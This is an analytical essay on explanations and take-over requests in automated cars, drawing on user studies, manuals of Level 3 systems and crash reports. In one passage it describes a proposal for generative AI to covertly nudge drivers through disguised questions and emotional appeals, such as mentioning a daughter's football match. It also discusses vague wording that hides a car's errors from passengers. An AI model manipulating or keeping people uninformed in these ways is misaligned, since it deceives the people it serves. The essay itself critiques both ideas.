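### Who thinks an explanation is necessary

A car could explain itself only when a particular driver wants it to, instead of teaching every driver the same signals. In *To Explain or Not to Explain* (2020), Shen, Yang and colleagues collected ratings for 1,103 driving clips, most about ten seconds long. Five students watched every clip, marked the moment the car should explain itself and scored how necessary the explanation was, from 0 to 1. The researchers dropped the highest and lowest scores and averaged the other three.

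The findings about types of driver come from a much smaller part of the study, in which 18 people rated 38 of the clips on a ten-point scale. Shen and colleagues classed participants as aggressive if they usually drove above 35 mph where the limit was 30, often changed lanes needlessly or described themselves as aggressive. They classed everyone else as cautious. Aggressive drivers rated explanations as 18% less necessary than cautious drivers did.

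The correlation between driver type and rating was weak, at −0.14, so driver type accounted for about 2% of the variation in ratings. The correlation with near-crashes was also weak, at 0.18. People's ratings of the same clip varied widely, with an average standard deviation of three points.

Ratings like these cannot show whether an explanation improves driving. The participants imagined being passengers in a car that drove itself, so they had no reason to consider whether a message would help them steer. They also had unlimited time to answer. Drivers who think explanations are unnecessary may be the most likely to pull out without checking the mirror. If so, a car designed to follow their preference would not warn the drivers who most need it.

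### A message for each driver or one for everyone

Connected Automated Driving's *Adaptive multimodal interaction in automated cars* (2024) describes interfaces that would adapt to the traffic, the weather and the driver's age and mental and physical state. To do this well, a car has to detect the driver's state and choose a message that suits it. Experiments have made more progress on detecting the driver's state than on choosing the message.

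Du, Zhou and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of mood in *Examining the effects of emotional valence and arousal on takeover performance*. They showed 32 students film clips that made them sad, angry, happy or calm, then gave them four seconds of lead time. Positive moods led to smoother take-overs, though excitement did not make them faster. A car that recognised an angry driver could therefore predict a rougher take-over. But everyone got the same request, so the experiment doesn't show what the car should tell an angry driver.

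Shen and colleagues trained a model to predict from camera images when an explanation was necessary. On a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is the usual level for guessing, it scored between 0.63 and 0.68. They meant the system to apply a different threshold to each person, but they assumed that this threshold was already known and left finding it to later work.

Ebel goes much further and proposes that generative AI prepare each driver individually, using cabin cameras, past behaviour, calendar entries and chat logs. Before a traffic jam, the car might play an AI-generated video of the scene on the central screen. Before an exit, it might ask whether the driver has taken this route before, so that they look up without realising why. It could also change the cabin lighting to match the traffic, or mention a daughter's football match to make the driver feel more responsible.

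Ebel argues that false alarms would not annoy drivers who never recognised them as alarms. This might reduce irritation, but it would also stop drivers from learning what the signals mean, and a driver who takes the question for small talk may not look up at all. A generated video could be worse, because it might show the jam in the wrong lane. Ebel acknowledges that false information could be fatal, and that such systems are hard to approve because they do not always produce the same output. Ebel tests none of these ideas.

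A uniform signal helps because people can practise responding to it. Drivers in Sportillo and colleagues' experiment saved two seconds by learning one car's request, and much of that gain could disappear if the request kept changing. Uniformity also helps people who drive more than one car.

Drivers can choose a language or a stronger vibration once, so the car does not have to guess what they need. This addresses the strongest argument against a uniform signal, which is that it suits some people badly. For example, a deaf driver cannot hear a spoken message, and a tourist who does not speak German cannot understand one in German.

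On present evidence, the request itself should be the same for everyone and reach the driver through at least two senses. The car can then adapt to the time available, which it can measure much more reliably than the driver's mood or skill. Chu and colleagues recommend something similar, with a simple alarm when time is short and information about the traffic when there is more time. For a planned exit, the car could also start the request earlier for a driver who has been slow before. If it misjudges the driver, the only harm is that the driver stops reading, for example, a little earlier than necessary.

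### Drivers missing from the samples

People with hearing loss are the most obvious group missing from these experiments. Even the experiment on their needs simulated hearing loss with earplugs. Martinez and Huang excluded people with certain cognitive or neurological conditions and required normal or corrected vision, as did Chu and colleagues. Arabian and colleagues excluded people with severe mobility impairments, who might need longer to reach the wheel. Their participants were all fluent in English, so the experiment does not show how well a one-word warning works in a second language.

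These experiments rely too heavily on students and often leave out middle-aged drivers. Martinez and Huang tested nobody between 30 and 64, an age range that includes many likely buyers of expensive cars. Few experiments include professional drivers, although they could provide the missing test of driving skill.

These studies also did not follow drivers who had used their own Level 3 car for months. Such drivers would have real experience of the automation, and any bad habits they had developed from using it. Recruiting them will be difficult while few of these cars are on the road.

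## How the needs of passengers in fully automated cars differ

In a fully automated car, nobody has to be ready to drive. When a Level 4 car that can handle roadworks comes to the lane closure behind the lorry, it slows down, lets the overtaking car pass, moves left and drives on. A passenger watching a film feels some braking and a change of lane. "Car on left" would be little use to this passenger, who doesn't have to steer.

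| | Level 3 driver after a take-over request | Passenger at Level 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts on the information | The driver | Usually nobody, since the car carries on |
| Deadline | Seconds | Usually none |
| Cost of a missing explanation | The driver may pull out into a car they have not seen | The passenger may be puzzled or uneasy |
| Cost of a wrong explanation | Possibly a crash | Too little trust in the car, or too much |
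| Detail wanted | The one or two facts that decide the manoeuvre | As much as the passenger likes |
| Can it wait until afterwards? | Only if it does not affect the manoeuvre | Usually |

A Level 4 car may stop when it reaches the limit of its operating conditions, and the passenger will then want to know how to finish the journey.

### Comfort, trust and the choice to ride

A passenger still decides whether to get into the car and whether to ride again. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues measured something close to this decision. Their 232 participants watched short videos of a simulated car that always drove correctly, and saw each scenario with three different explanations. If the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, one explanation might correctly give the pedestrian as the reason, another might wrongly give a cyclist, and the third might say that the car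 was merging right because of a cyclist.

| Explanation | Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | Would rely on the car instead of taking control |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5.16 | 37% |
| Wrong reason | 3.68 | 24% |
| Wrong action and wrong reason | 2.84 | 16% |

When an explanation named the wrong action, participants' confidence was about half a point lower if that action would have caused an accident, even though the car never took it. Participants saw the same drive three times with different explanations, which may have made the errors more noticeable than they would be on a real journey. Even so, a false explanation can reduce people's confidence in a car that drives well.

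Some of what passengers want to know is about the service more than the driving. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) found that users' trust grew with good rides and tended to fall in complex traffic or bad weather. Some users also criticized the cars because the service stopped in bad weather, and one complained that they "simply operate in their comfort zone". Stopping the service may well be the safe choice, so it would help to explain why before people book. In a Level 3 car, the same limit would trigger a take-over request, and the driver would have to deal with the weather.

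### One experiment for two levels

*Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* covers Levels 3 and 4 together. This online survey compared no explanation with three lengths of explanation, given as text alone or as text with a voice. The paper labels the lengths L1, L2 and L3 after the levels of situation awareness, so its "L3" does not refer to Level 3 driving.

| Information | Trust | Mental effort | Satisfaction |
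|---|---|---|---|
| Short: what the car detected | Not significantly above no explanation | About the same as no explanation | Higher than for the long version, if text only |
| Medium: also what it meant | Highest | Higher than with no explanation | Higher than for the long version, if text only |
| Long: also what might happen next | Not significantly above no explanation | About the same as no explanation | Higher with a voice than without |

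Adding a voice raised awareness scores slightly but made no significant difference to trust. The amount of information accounted for only about 3% of the variation in trust ratings.

The paper gives no separate results for the two levels, and nobody in the experiment had to take over. In the six videos, the car did things such as waiting a long time to turn left, braking hard to meet a speed limit or stopping for an ambulance, then drove on. A passenger would have these experiences. So could a Level 3 driver who looks up and wonders what the car is doing, but not one who has just received a take-over request.

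Viewers were quite satisfied with short text and no voice, but they were already looking at the screen. A Level 3 driver looking at a tablet would miss the text, so the viewers' satisfaction doesn't show that text alone would work for that driver.

### Vague and specific explanations

*A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) tested how much detail passengers want when the detail may expose the car's mistakes. Wearing virtual-reality headsets, 39 people took three rides of about four or five minutes in a simulated Level 4 car. They could not take over, and the car obeyed the rules and avoided collisions on every ride. A voice announced what was ahead and why the car was stopping, moving or changing lanes.

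On one ride, the voice was deliberately vague, calling every traffic light a "traffic sign", every pedestrian a "road user" and everything else that moved a "vehicle". On the other two rides, it used specific words, which revealed when the car had mistaken one thing for another.

| Ride | Wrong explanations | Felt safety (1–7) | Anxiety (1–7) | Wish to take over (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | None exposed | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
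| Specific, few errors | 1 of 22 | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Specific, many errors | 12 of 24 | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

Anxiety was significantly higher on the ride with many errors than on either of the other two rides. One passenger wanted to look at the buildings but felt obliged to keep checking that the car was making the right decisions. This passenger ended up supervising the car, which is a Level 2 driver's job.

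The paper's abstract also states that vague explanations made people feel less safe, but the data do not support this. Felt safety was only 0.04 points lower on the vague ride than on the ride with few errors, and the difference was not significant. One passenger found the vague wording reassuring because it was always correct, while others wanted to hear whether the light was red or green.

The experiment also doesn't quite show that vagueness protects passengers from anxiety. Showing that would require a ride on which the car made many errors and the voice described them vaguely. The word "vehicle" hides the error when the automated car mistakes another car for a van, but not when it mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist, because the voice would then call a person on foot a vehicle.

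The earlier paper *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2023) almost certainly reports the same experiment, so it is unlikely to be separate evidence. It has the same number of participants and identical averages, but leaves out the ride with many errors. Its average ranks for felt safety, 2.15 and 2.22, are impossible with only two rides, because the two averages would have to have a mean of 1.5.

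The 2023 paper concludes that specific explanations make passengers want to take over even when there are few errors. The evidence for this is weak, because the p-value of 0.037 does not account for the third ride. Multiplying it by three, the correction the later paper uses, gives 0.11.

### Hiding an error from a passenger or from a driver

A passenger gains little from hearing that the car confuses vans with cars if it still drives safely. "Vehicle ahead" is true and spares them some worry. Such vague wording is harder to justify when half of the car's explanations are wrong. A passenger who knew this would have good reason to be anxious, even though nothing had gone wrong yet, and might choose not to ride again. Vague wording would keep them calm by withholding information relevant to that choice.

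Hiding an error from a Level 3 driver can be more dangerous than hiding it from a passenger in a fully automated car, because the driver can intervene. In the earlier example of the Tesla that read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph, the message "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating" would reveal the mistake. "Adjusting speed to the traffic sign" would describe what the car was doing just as accurately, but it would give the driver no reason to intervene.

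On the other hand, a Level 3 driver who hears "van ahead" but sees a car might take over unnecessarily. The passengers wanted to take over more strongly on the ride with many errors, which suggests that this could happen, though they couldn't actually take over.

A sensible compromise would be to give Level 3 drivers specific information where a mistake would change what the car does, such as the speed limit or the colour of a traffic light, and to leave out the make-up of the traffic where a mistake would not. Some mistakes fall in between, as when the car takes a pedestrian for a cyclist. It still detects an obstacle but may overestimate how fast they will move.

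### When an in-car voice should speak

Level 4 taxis already carry paying passengers without a driver, so when to give those passengers information is a practical question. For instance, when a Waymo taxi stops for longer than usual, it may display "Yielding to pedestrians!" with a picture of where the pedestrians are, according to Tekkesinoglu and colleagues.

*When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) compared a voice that spoke immediately at every event with a selective one that could speak immediately, wait 20 seconds or stay silent. The 41 participants were aged 19 to 30 and sat in the front passenger seat of a simulated Level 4 car. They watched the road, used a phone with regular pauses, or watched a video on the phone without a break. The table gives their ratings out of seven, first for the immediate voice and then for the selective one.

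| Event | Passenger's activity | Selective voice | Interruption | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 3.68 → 1.49 | 4.71 → 2.39 |
| Roadworks | Watching the road | Silent | 3.90 → 1.63 | 3.85 → 2.51 |
| Emergency vehicle | Phone with pauses | Immediate | 1.90 → 2.46 | 5.88 → 5.93 |
| Later arrival | Phone with pauses | 20 seconds later | 4.02 → 2.56 | 3.98 → 4.22 |
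| Blocked drop-off point | Video | 20 seconds later | 4.34 → 2.51 | 5.10 → 4.78 |
| Slight slowdown | Video | Silent | 4.39 → 2.20 | 3.56 → 2.44 |

Passengers felt less interrupted when messages were delayed, and found them about as useful as immediate ones. Leaving the messages out also reduced interruption, but passengers missed the information, and some missed the confirmation that the car had noticed the pedestrian. Average trust was practically the same with both voices.

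The emergency vehicle is a useful check because both voices gave the same message at the same moment. Passengers still rated the selective voice as slightly more interrupting for this event, perhaps because a message stands out more when the car is otherwise quiet. The experiment paired each event with only one selective response, so it cannot show whether passengers would have preferred a different one, such as a delayed message about the pedestrian.

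None of this timing applies to a take-over, because a delay of 20 seconds is twice the ten seconds that Regulation 157 normally allows before the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre. A fully automated car should also avoid disturbing a passenger who is absorbed in a video, but a Level 3 driver doing the same has the greatest need for information about the road, because they know the least about it.

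Passengers who already trusted automated cars liked the selective voice much more than those with less trust, who wanted more confirmation. A Level 4 car could let passengers choose a quieter setting, since a poor choice would rarely endanger anyone.

Saying nothing by default is worse for passengers who cannot see the road. The selective voice did not mention the pedestrian because the passenger could see them through the windscreen, which a blind passenger could not do. *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025) reports that blind and low-vision people are used to trusting others with their safety, but that this trust has limits and depends on timely explanations.

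### How the 2024 review groups the levels

Tekkesinoglu and colleagues reviewed 135 papers, only 67 of which specify whom their explanations are for. They sort the functions of explanations into two groups, one for Levels 1 to 3 and one for Levels 4 and 5. They describe the first group as cars whose driver is responsible for watching the road. That is true of Levels 1 and 2 but wrong for Level 3, where the driver may look away until the car asks them to take over.

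| Function of the explanation | Levels in the review | What changes once Level 3 is treated separately |
|---|---|---|
| Maintaining situation awareness | 1–3 and 4–5 | A Level 3 driver may have none to maintain, and has to build it after the request |
| Safe transition to manual driving | 1–3 | This becomes the main function at Level 3 |
| Supporting calibrated trust | 1–3 | It also matters to passengers, who decide whether to ride |
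| Teaching people about driving | 4–5 | A Level 3 car could also do this, after the event |
| Safe interaction with other road users | 4–5 | It applies at Level 3 too while the car is driving |

The mistake could lead a designer to rely on a display that continuously shows how certain the car is. Such a display suits a driver who has to watch the road anyway, but a Level 3 driver may not look at it for half an hour, so the designer cannot count on it to prepare the driver for a take-over.

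*Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, the 2021 survey by Omeiza and colleagues, instead draws the line between Levels 2 and 3. It rates the need for explanation as low for Levels 0 to 2 and high from Level 3 up, because more automated cars are more complex. The line is better placed there, but complexity is an unhelpful reason for it. Whether a person has to act matters more, since passengers in a Level 5 car can safely ignore most of what it could explain, even though it may be far more complex than a Level 3 car.

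The review is more helpful on timing, because it distinguishes explanations that the car gives unprompted from those that people ask for, and critical situations from harmless ones. A Level 3 car must give its take-over message unprompted, in a situation that may be critical. Many explanations for passengers, such as why the car took a different route, can wait until the passenger asks.

### Passengers who can act

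The contrast between drivers and passengers is less clear in a Level 4 car with a steering wheel. Suppose such a car can drive itself only on motorways, and its owner wants to go on to a village. If the owner agrees to drive the last part, they need the same facts about the road as a Level 3 driver, but they have more time because a Level 4 car must be able to stop safely by itself if they do not respond.

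The owner also needs to know their role at any moment. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, asks regulators to make the role of the driver or fallback user clear and consistent. A person who thinks the car can always stop by itself may treat a Level 3 take-over request as optional.

A passenger in a car without a steering wheel may still want to stop it, for example because they feel ill or smell smoke. They then need to know whether the car has accepted the request, where it will stop and how long that will take. If they smell smoke, they need this information quickly, and "stopping in 200 metres" is much more useful than an explanation of how the car chose the place.

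A passenger may also see a danger that the car has missed, such as a flooded road. If the car has a stop button, vague explanations could leave the passenger with no reason to press it, just as they could leave a driver with no reason to brake. The case for hiding errors from passengers is therefore strongest when the errors are harmless and the passenger can do nothing about them.

### Remote staff

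At Level 4, remote staff do some of the work that a driver does at Level 3. In the motorway crash example, the Level 3 car handed over because it could not follow the emergency crews' directions. A document the UK submitted in April 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let manufacturers use remote intervention to respond to instructions such as to pull over or avoid a road.

Like the driver who looks up from a film, the remote worker has to understand an unfamiliar scene, but the worker cannot look out of the window. If the car is waiting safely, the worker can take time to study camera images and the car's description of the problem. If it is still moving, the worker may have as little time as a driver. The worker may also need to see errors that would only worry a passenger. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues class remote operators with pedestrians and cyclists, as people outside the car,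 although a pedestrian mainly needs to know whether the car will stop.

Passengers may also need an explanation about the remote worker. Fernández Llorca and Gómez recommend telling passengers from the start whether they are dealing with an AI system or a human, because they may otherwise wonder whether somebody is driving the car remotely.

### Records for investigators

Investigators need records at every level of automation, regardless of how much explanation the people in the car wanted. After a Level 3 crash, they must establish who was driving, when the take-over request came and what the driver heard. For a Level 4 car without a driver, they can skip those questions but still need to know what the car detected and why it acted as it did.

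An automated car cannot save all its sensor data. Fernández Llorca and Gómez cite an estimate that a car's sensors produce between 1.4 and 19 terabytes an hour, and suggest that cars should save data selectively, for example when they interact with other road users. However, a car might discard the data about a cyclist because it failed to detect the cyclist.

Tekkesinoglu and colleagues are optimistic that explainable AI can already answer what happened in a crash, how it happened and why, including who breached a duty. But whether someone breached a duty is a legal judgement, and a generated explanation may not be faithful to the real cause of the car's decision. A record of detections and commands made at the time is better evidence than a generated explanation. With such a record, the car can also tell its passenger "vehicle ahead" while storing that it mistook the car ahead for a van.

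## Level 3 cars on public roads

Honda, Mercedes-Benz and BMW have each released a Level 3 car to customers. Their manuals and announcements describe what the driver saw and heard during a take-over, so they are good evidence of what manufacturers chose to tell drivers. They cannot show whether this information helped, because that would require data from the road, and very little is available.

### Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot

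The most detailed document is Mercedes-Benz's *S-Class DRIVE PILOT Supplement* (2024), a manual for American owners. Drive Pilot drove on approved divided highways at up to 40 mph (about 65 km/h) and could not change lanes. It handed control back to the driver at roadworks, tunnels and accidents, in darkness, cold or rain, and when it detected a pedestrian near the lane or an emergency vehicle with its lights on.

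Some of its limits were unrelated to the road. A camera had to see the driver's eyes, so very dark sunglasses could end the automated drive. Going by the manual's wording, running out of washer fluid could also end it.

An urgent take-over went like this:

1. Lights on the steering wheel pulsed red, a tone sounded on and off, and the display behind the wheel showed "Take full control of vehicle!"
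2. If the driver did not respond, the tones came faster and the seat belt tightened.
3. After ten seconds at most, the car braked briefly as a last warning, switched on the hazard lights and braked to a standstill. The display added that an emergency stop had begun.
4. Once stationary, the car applied the parking brake, unlocked the doors and, if possible, called Mercedes-Benz's emergency centre.

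The driver could cancel the stop at any point by taking over.

The urgent message was the same for a crash ahead as for an empty washer tank. A crash may leave the driver only seconds to find a manoeuvre, but a driver with an empty washer tank can keep driving. The driver could usually tell which it was by looking at the road. That would not have worked at the lane closure behind the lorry, and the message would not have included anything about the cones or the overtaking car.

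Drive Pilot gave reasons when the driver had more time to read them. If the driver pressed the button while the system was unavailable, the display showed why. After a take-over, it showed "DRIVE PILOT Off". The manual lists this message with trailing dots, which suggests that the car could add a reason there too.

It also gave early notice of predictable take-overs. During the automated drive, the display showed the greatest distance left before the next tunnel or unsuitable stretch of road. As the car got closer, a message appeared, and later the lights on the wheel and the displayed distance turned yellow. The red signals followed only if the driver did nothing. This fits the simulator study by Wiehr and colleagues, in which participants valued early notice far more than reasons. The manual does not give the wording of the early message, so it is unclear whether the message named the tunnel.

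The manual tells drivers to look at the road and "gather your bearings" before they put their hands on the wheel. That is the right order, but drivers had to remember it because the urgent message did not include it. American owners had at least some preparation, since California's vehicle licensing authority announced that they had to watch a video about the system before Mercedes-Benz would activate it (California DMV, 2023). The announcement includes no such rule for a partner or friend who borrows the car.

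A driver who wondered whether to take over without being asked got less help. The display highlighted the vehicle ahead in turquoise, which showed that the car had detected that one vehicle. Mercedes-Benz nevertheless expected drivers in its European manual to take over "when the circumstances require", as well as on request. In its American manual, the company mainly asks drivers to act on evident irregularities. It also warns that in rare cases the car may not react when another road user touches it, and so may not issue a request, though the driver would probably feel the contact.

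### Honda's Traffic Jam Pilot and BMW's Personal Pilot L3

Honda's system worked only in traffic jams. According to Honda's *PRESS INFORMATION* (2021), a Japanese document, the system started below about 30 km/h, with vehicles in front and behind, and handed control back to the driver above about 50 km/h or when the jam cleared. The typical cause of a take-over was therefore harmless and easy to see.

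Honda put indicator lights on the steering wheel, above the navigation screen and on the glovebox. During a take-over request, they all turned orange and a warning sounded. A message appeared on the display behind the steering wheel and on the navigation screen, where the driver might have been watching television. Honda's English version reads "Traffic Jam Pilot is deactivated. Please begin operating the vehicle." If the driver did not respond, the alarm grew louder, the seat belt tugged and the message changed to a blunter one, roughly "Please drive yourself".

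Showing the message on the screen the driver is watching is a good idea, but the wording is misleading. Taken literally, it means that the car has already stopped driving itself, although the car could still go through all these warnings and then come to a stop on its own. A driver who believes the message may grab the wheel before looking at the road.

Honda's instrument display also showed the lanes and the other vehicles the car had detected. A driver who looked at it might have seen a car approaching from behind, but Honda does not specify how far back the display extended.

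BMW's announcements contain much less information. BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* describes a system for German motorways that worked at up to 60 km/h, even in the dark. The car used "visual and acoustic signals" to prompt the driver to take over, and came to a controlled standstill if the driver did not. BMW Group's *Road to autonomous driving* adds that the driver had to resume driving "within a few seconds", for example at roadworks.

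The table compares the three systems. A dash means that these documents do not cover the point.

| | Mercedes-Benz (US manual) | BMW | Honda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Up to 65 km/h | Up to 60 km/h | Starts below about 30 km/h, ends above about 50 km/h |
| Darkness | No | Yes | — |
| Bad weather | No rain or snow | — | No heavy rain, snow or thick fog |
| Early notice | Yes, with the distance left | — | — |
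| First urgent signals | Red lights, tone, text | Visual and acoustic signals | Orange lights, warning sound, text on two screens |
| Later signals | Faster tones, seat belt | — | Louder alarm, new text, seat belt |
| Reason in the urgent message | None | — | Only that the function has ended |
| Time before the car starts to stop | Ten seconds at most | — | — |
| If the driver does nothing | Brakes to a standstill with hazard lights on, then calls for help if possible | Controlled standstill | Slows with hazard lights and horn, and moves to the shoulder if it can |

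None of these documents describes an urgent message about surrounding traffic, such as "car on left". The omission is less serious at these speeds than at 130 km/h, because a car travelling at 60 km/h can brake firmly to a stop in 35 metres and can often avoid a hazard without the driver's help.

In *We try Personal Pilot*, Pollard (2024) describes watching a video in the car on a simulated motorway at BMW's development centre in the Czech Republic and not noticing a cardboard box in the lane. The car stopped safely, with warning lights and sounds. The driver can then take time to find out what is happening, provided the traffic behind stops too.

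### Crash and disengagement reports

The US road safety agency NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes if an automated system was in use within the 30 seconds before the crash. That window suits research on take-overs because it includes crashes just after the driver has taken control. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, counted 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025, of which four involved a Level 3 prototype.

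Four crashes are too few to support any conclusion, and they may not have involved customers' Level 3 cars. Espeland set out to analyse Levels 4 and 5, and the word "prototype" suggests test cars. The number also can't be turned into a crash rate because companies do not have to report how many cars they operate or how far those cars drive, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Companies can also ask the agency to keep the written account of a crash confidential, and that account is the most likely place to find what the car told the driver.

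On an internet forum, a user called Daniel in SD posted the text of two collision reports from Mercedes-Benz in California. In one, a test car in Level 3 mode braked to a stop because a truck seemed to be drifting into its lane, and another truck hit it from behind. In the other, the driver switched Level 3 off to reach an exit, then braked while looking for a gap in the next lane. An SUV hit the car from behind about ten seconds after the driver had switched Level 3 off. Nobody reported injuries.

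In the exit crash, the driver had not been surprised by a request and knew why they were taking over, so giving a reason would have told them nothing new. A message about the SUV might have made them brake more gently, but the report attributes the collision to the SUV's late reaction.

California also collects reports of "disengagements", cases where a safety driver takes control because of a technical failure or another concern. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) covers more than nine million test miles in the year to November 2025. But the reporting requirement applies only to testing, and Mercedes-Benz's customers drove under a deployment permit, so the state did not count their take-overs.

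Even the test figures are hard to use, because each company decides what counts as a disengagement. The Robot Report, a robotics news site, noted that companies reported 6,570 disengagements for 2023 and that Mercedes-Benz reported none. Mercedes-Benz could have had excellent software or used a narrow definition.

In February 2026, the California DMV expected to replace these reports that year. The proposed rules would require companies to report the miles that customers drive and any system failures that affect the driving. The mileage would be an improvement, but an ordinary take-over request, such as one at a tunnel, is not a failure, so it would presumably still go uncounted.

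Better data may already exist inside the cars. Drive Pilot stored the time of each take-over request and of each change of control. The interval between them approximates the take-over time that researchers measure in simulators, but for drivers who really had been reading or watching a film. According to the manual, the car does not send these records to Mercedes-Benz, but a workshop can read them out if the owner asks. Records from a few hundred willing owners could provide the first solid figures on how quickly customers take over, but would not show how well they do it.

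Published test drives do not fill the gap. Pollard's drive involved one person and one box. Addington (2025), summarising a road test by the German motoring club ADAC, wrote that Drive Pilot "often disengages" and did not work in tunnels, in rain or at dusk, but gave no count of the disengagements. If the description is accurate, frequent disengagements could add to the risk of habituation.

Before the launch, Honda simulated about ten million situations and drove test cars 1.3 million kilometres on Japanese motorways. It concluded that the system would not itself cause a crash and could halve the number of injury crashes in jams. This is evidence about the automation rather than about how drivers take over from it. Honda (2021) planned only 100 cars, all for lease, so researchers could have learned little about rare events even from a complete record of their use.

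### Why Mercedes-Benz and BMW dropped Level 3

In January 2026, Mercedes-Benz confirmed that its revised S-Class would not have Drive Pilot. A company spokesperson quoted in Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* said that the system did not offer customers much benefit and that a better one would follow in two or three years. The company described the decision as a pause.

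BMW soon followed. *Autonomous Driving*, a report by the German technology news site heise, says BMW would no longer offer Personal Pilot L3 in the revised 7 Series and that the company cited limited customer benefit and a lack of demand. GearCrushers, a car website relaying an Automotive News report, says a BMW spokesperson also mentioned the high cost of the system and of validating it.

The narrow conditions explain much of the low demand. American customers paid $2,500 a year for a system that worked on some highways in California and Nevada, in daylight and good weather, at up to 40 mph. From the end of 2024, the German version could drive at up to 95 km/h, still well below normal motorway speed. BMW charged €6,000 for a system that worked only up to 60 km/h. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* reports that the replacement, a Level 2 system for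 speeds up to 130 km/h, costs €1,450 in the new iX3.

Level 3 also needed expensive lidar sensors. Jacobs adds in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that Mercedes-Benz had ended its contract with its lidar supplier, Luminar, which later went bankrupt.

Neither company gave a reason that concerned take-overs. This is only weak evidence that take-overs went well, because few people bought the systems, the cars drove slowly, and manufacturers have little incentive to volunteer a safety problem. Take-overs may also have mattered indirectly, since a system that keeps handing back control is little use to a driver who wants to watch a film.

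The withdrawals also leave researchers with fewer long-term Level 3 owners to study.

### Hands-free driving under supervision

Both companies now concentrate on Level 2 systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel but require them to watch the road. DeMattia reports in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* that the Mercedes-Benz version will work at up to 85 mph (137 km/h) and reach the whole country in spring 2027. Audi, which introduced a Level 3 system in 2017 and later abandoned it, announced a similar Level 2 system in 2026. According to Carscoops' *Audi Gives Its Biggest SUV Level 2 Hands-Free Driving*, a camera tracks the driver's eyes and head, and the system gives increasingly insistent alerts, then brings the car to a controlled stop if the driver still does not respond.

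This changes what the driver needs to be told. A Level 2 driver should already be watching the road, so the information they get mainly needs to help them notice the car's mistakes. The car may not issue a take-over request. In its position paper on hands-free driving, *Freihändiges Fahren mit Fahrerassistenzsystemen (SAE Level 2)*, ADAC (2025) stresses that drivers must step in on their own initiative when the system reaches its limits or makes a mistake.

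Displays of what the car has detected are therefore more useful here than at Level 3, and the silent-failure experiment by Wang and colleagues applies directly. The driver also has more need to know what the car is about to do and less need to know the reasons for a take-over.

A supervising driver at the lane closure could not see the cones behind the lorry either, but would have no tablet to put down. The car could also pass on the radio warning as soon as it arrived, without asking the driver to take over. The message "Car on left" would still be useful.

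BMW's system suggests a lane change, and the driver agrees by looking in the side mirror. At the lane closure, a driver might look in the left mirror to check for traffic, see the overtaking vehicle and decide to wait, but the system could treat that glance as agreement. BMW says the car changes lanes only when traffic permits, so safety would then depend on the car having detected the overtaking vehicle. A display of the vehicles the car has detected would let the driver check this.

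### Who is driving?

Supervised and Level 3 driving can look almost the same from the driver's seat, because in both the car steers and the driver's hands are free. BMW offered both in the 7 Series, where a driver could watch a video in a jam at 50 km/h but had to watch the road at 100 km/h. ADAC warns of "mode confusion" in hands-free driving, where drivers lose track of what the car is doing and what they still have to do.

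The signals do not always make it obvious whether the driver must keep watching the road. In Honda's car, a blue light on the steering wheel meant that the driver could let go but had to keep watching. When the lights above the navigation screen and on the glovebox also turned blue, the driver could look away. After a take-over, the car went back to helping with speed and steering, so the driver had to supervise it instead of having sole control.

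Mercedes-Benz gave its Level 3 drivers slightly conflicting advice. Its *Steering Wheel Light Information* said that a turquoise light meant they could focus on other activities until it was time to take the wheel, but the manual said they should always observe the lights. A driver watching a film on the central screen can notice when a light changes, but can hardly keep watching it.

Red lights are less of a problem. In BMW's manual for the X1, a red light with a sound means a Level 2 driver must take hold of the wheel at once and watch the traffic. Drive Pilot's pulsing red light called for much the same response.

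Some drivers fail to supervise cars that require it. *太危险，男子高速打开“智驾”后睡着了！* (李 and 曹, 2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 a motorist in eastern China filmed a man asleep at the wheel on a motorway with driver assistance switched on. The motorist drove alongside for about three minutes and sounded the horn several times without waking him.

The same report describes two crashes in Hunan province. One driver turned round to fetch a phone from the back seat, and the other bent down to pick up a water bottle. Both cars veered left into the central barrier. The driver who reached for the phone believed the system could fully control the car.

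These were not failures of Level 3. China's police ministry stressed that no car on sale in the country had automated driving and that the driver remained responsible. The sleeping man may simply have been exhausted, but the driver reaching for the phone had clearly misunderstood who was driving. A message about the traffic would not have corrected that misunderstanding. The driver needed to know before letting go of the wheel that they still had to supervise the car.
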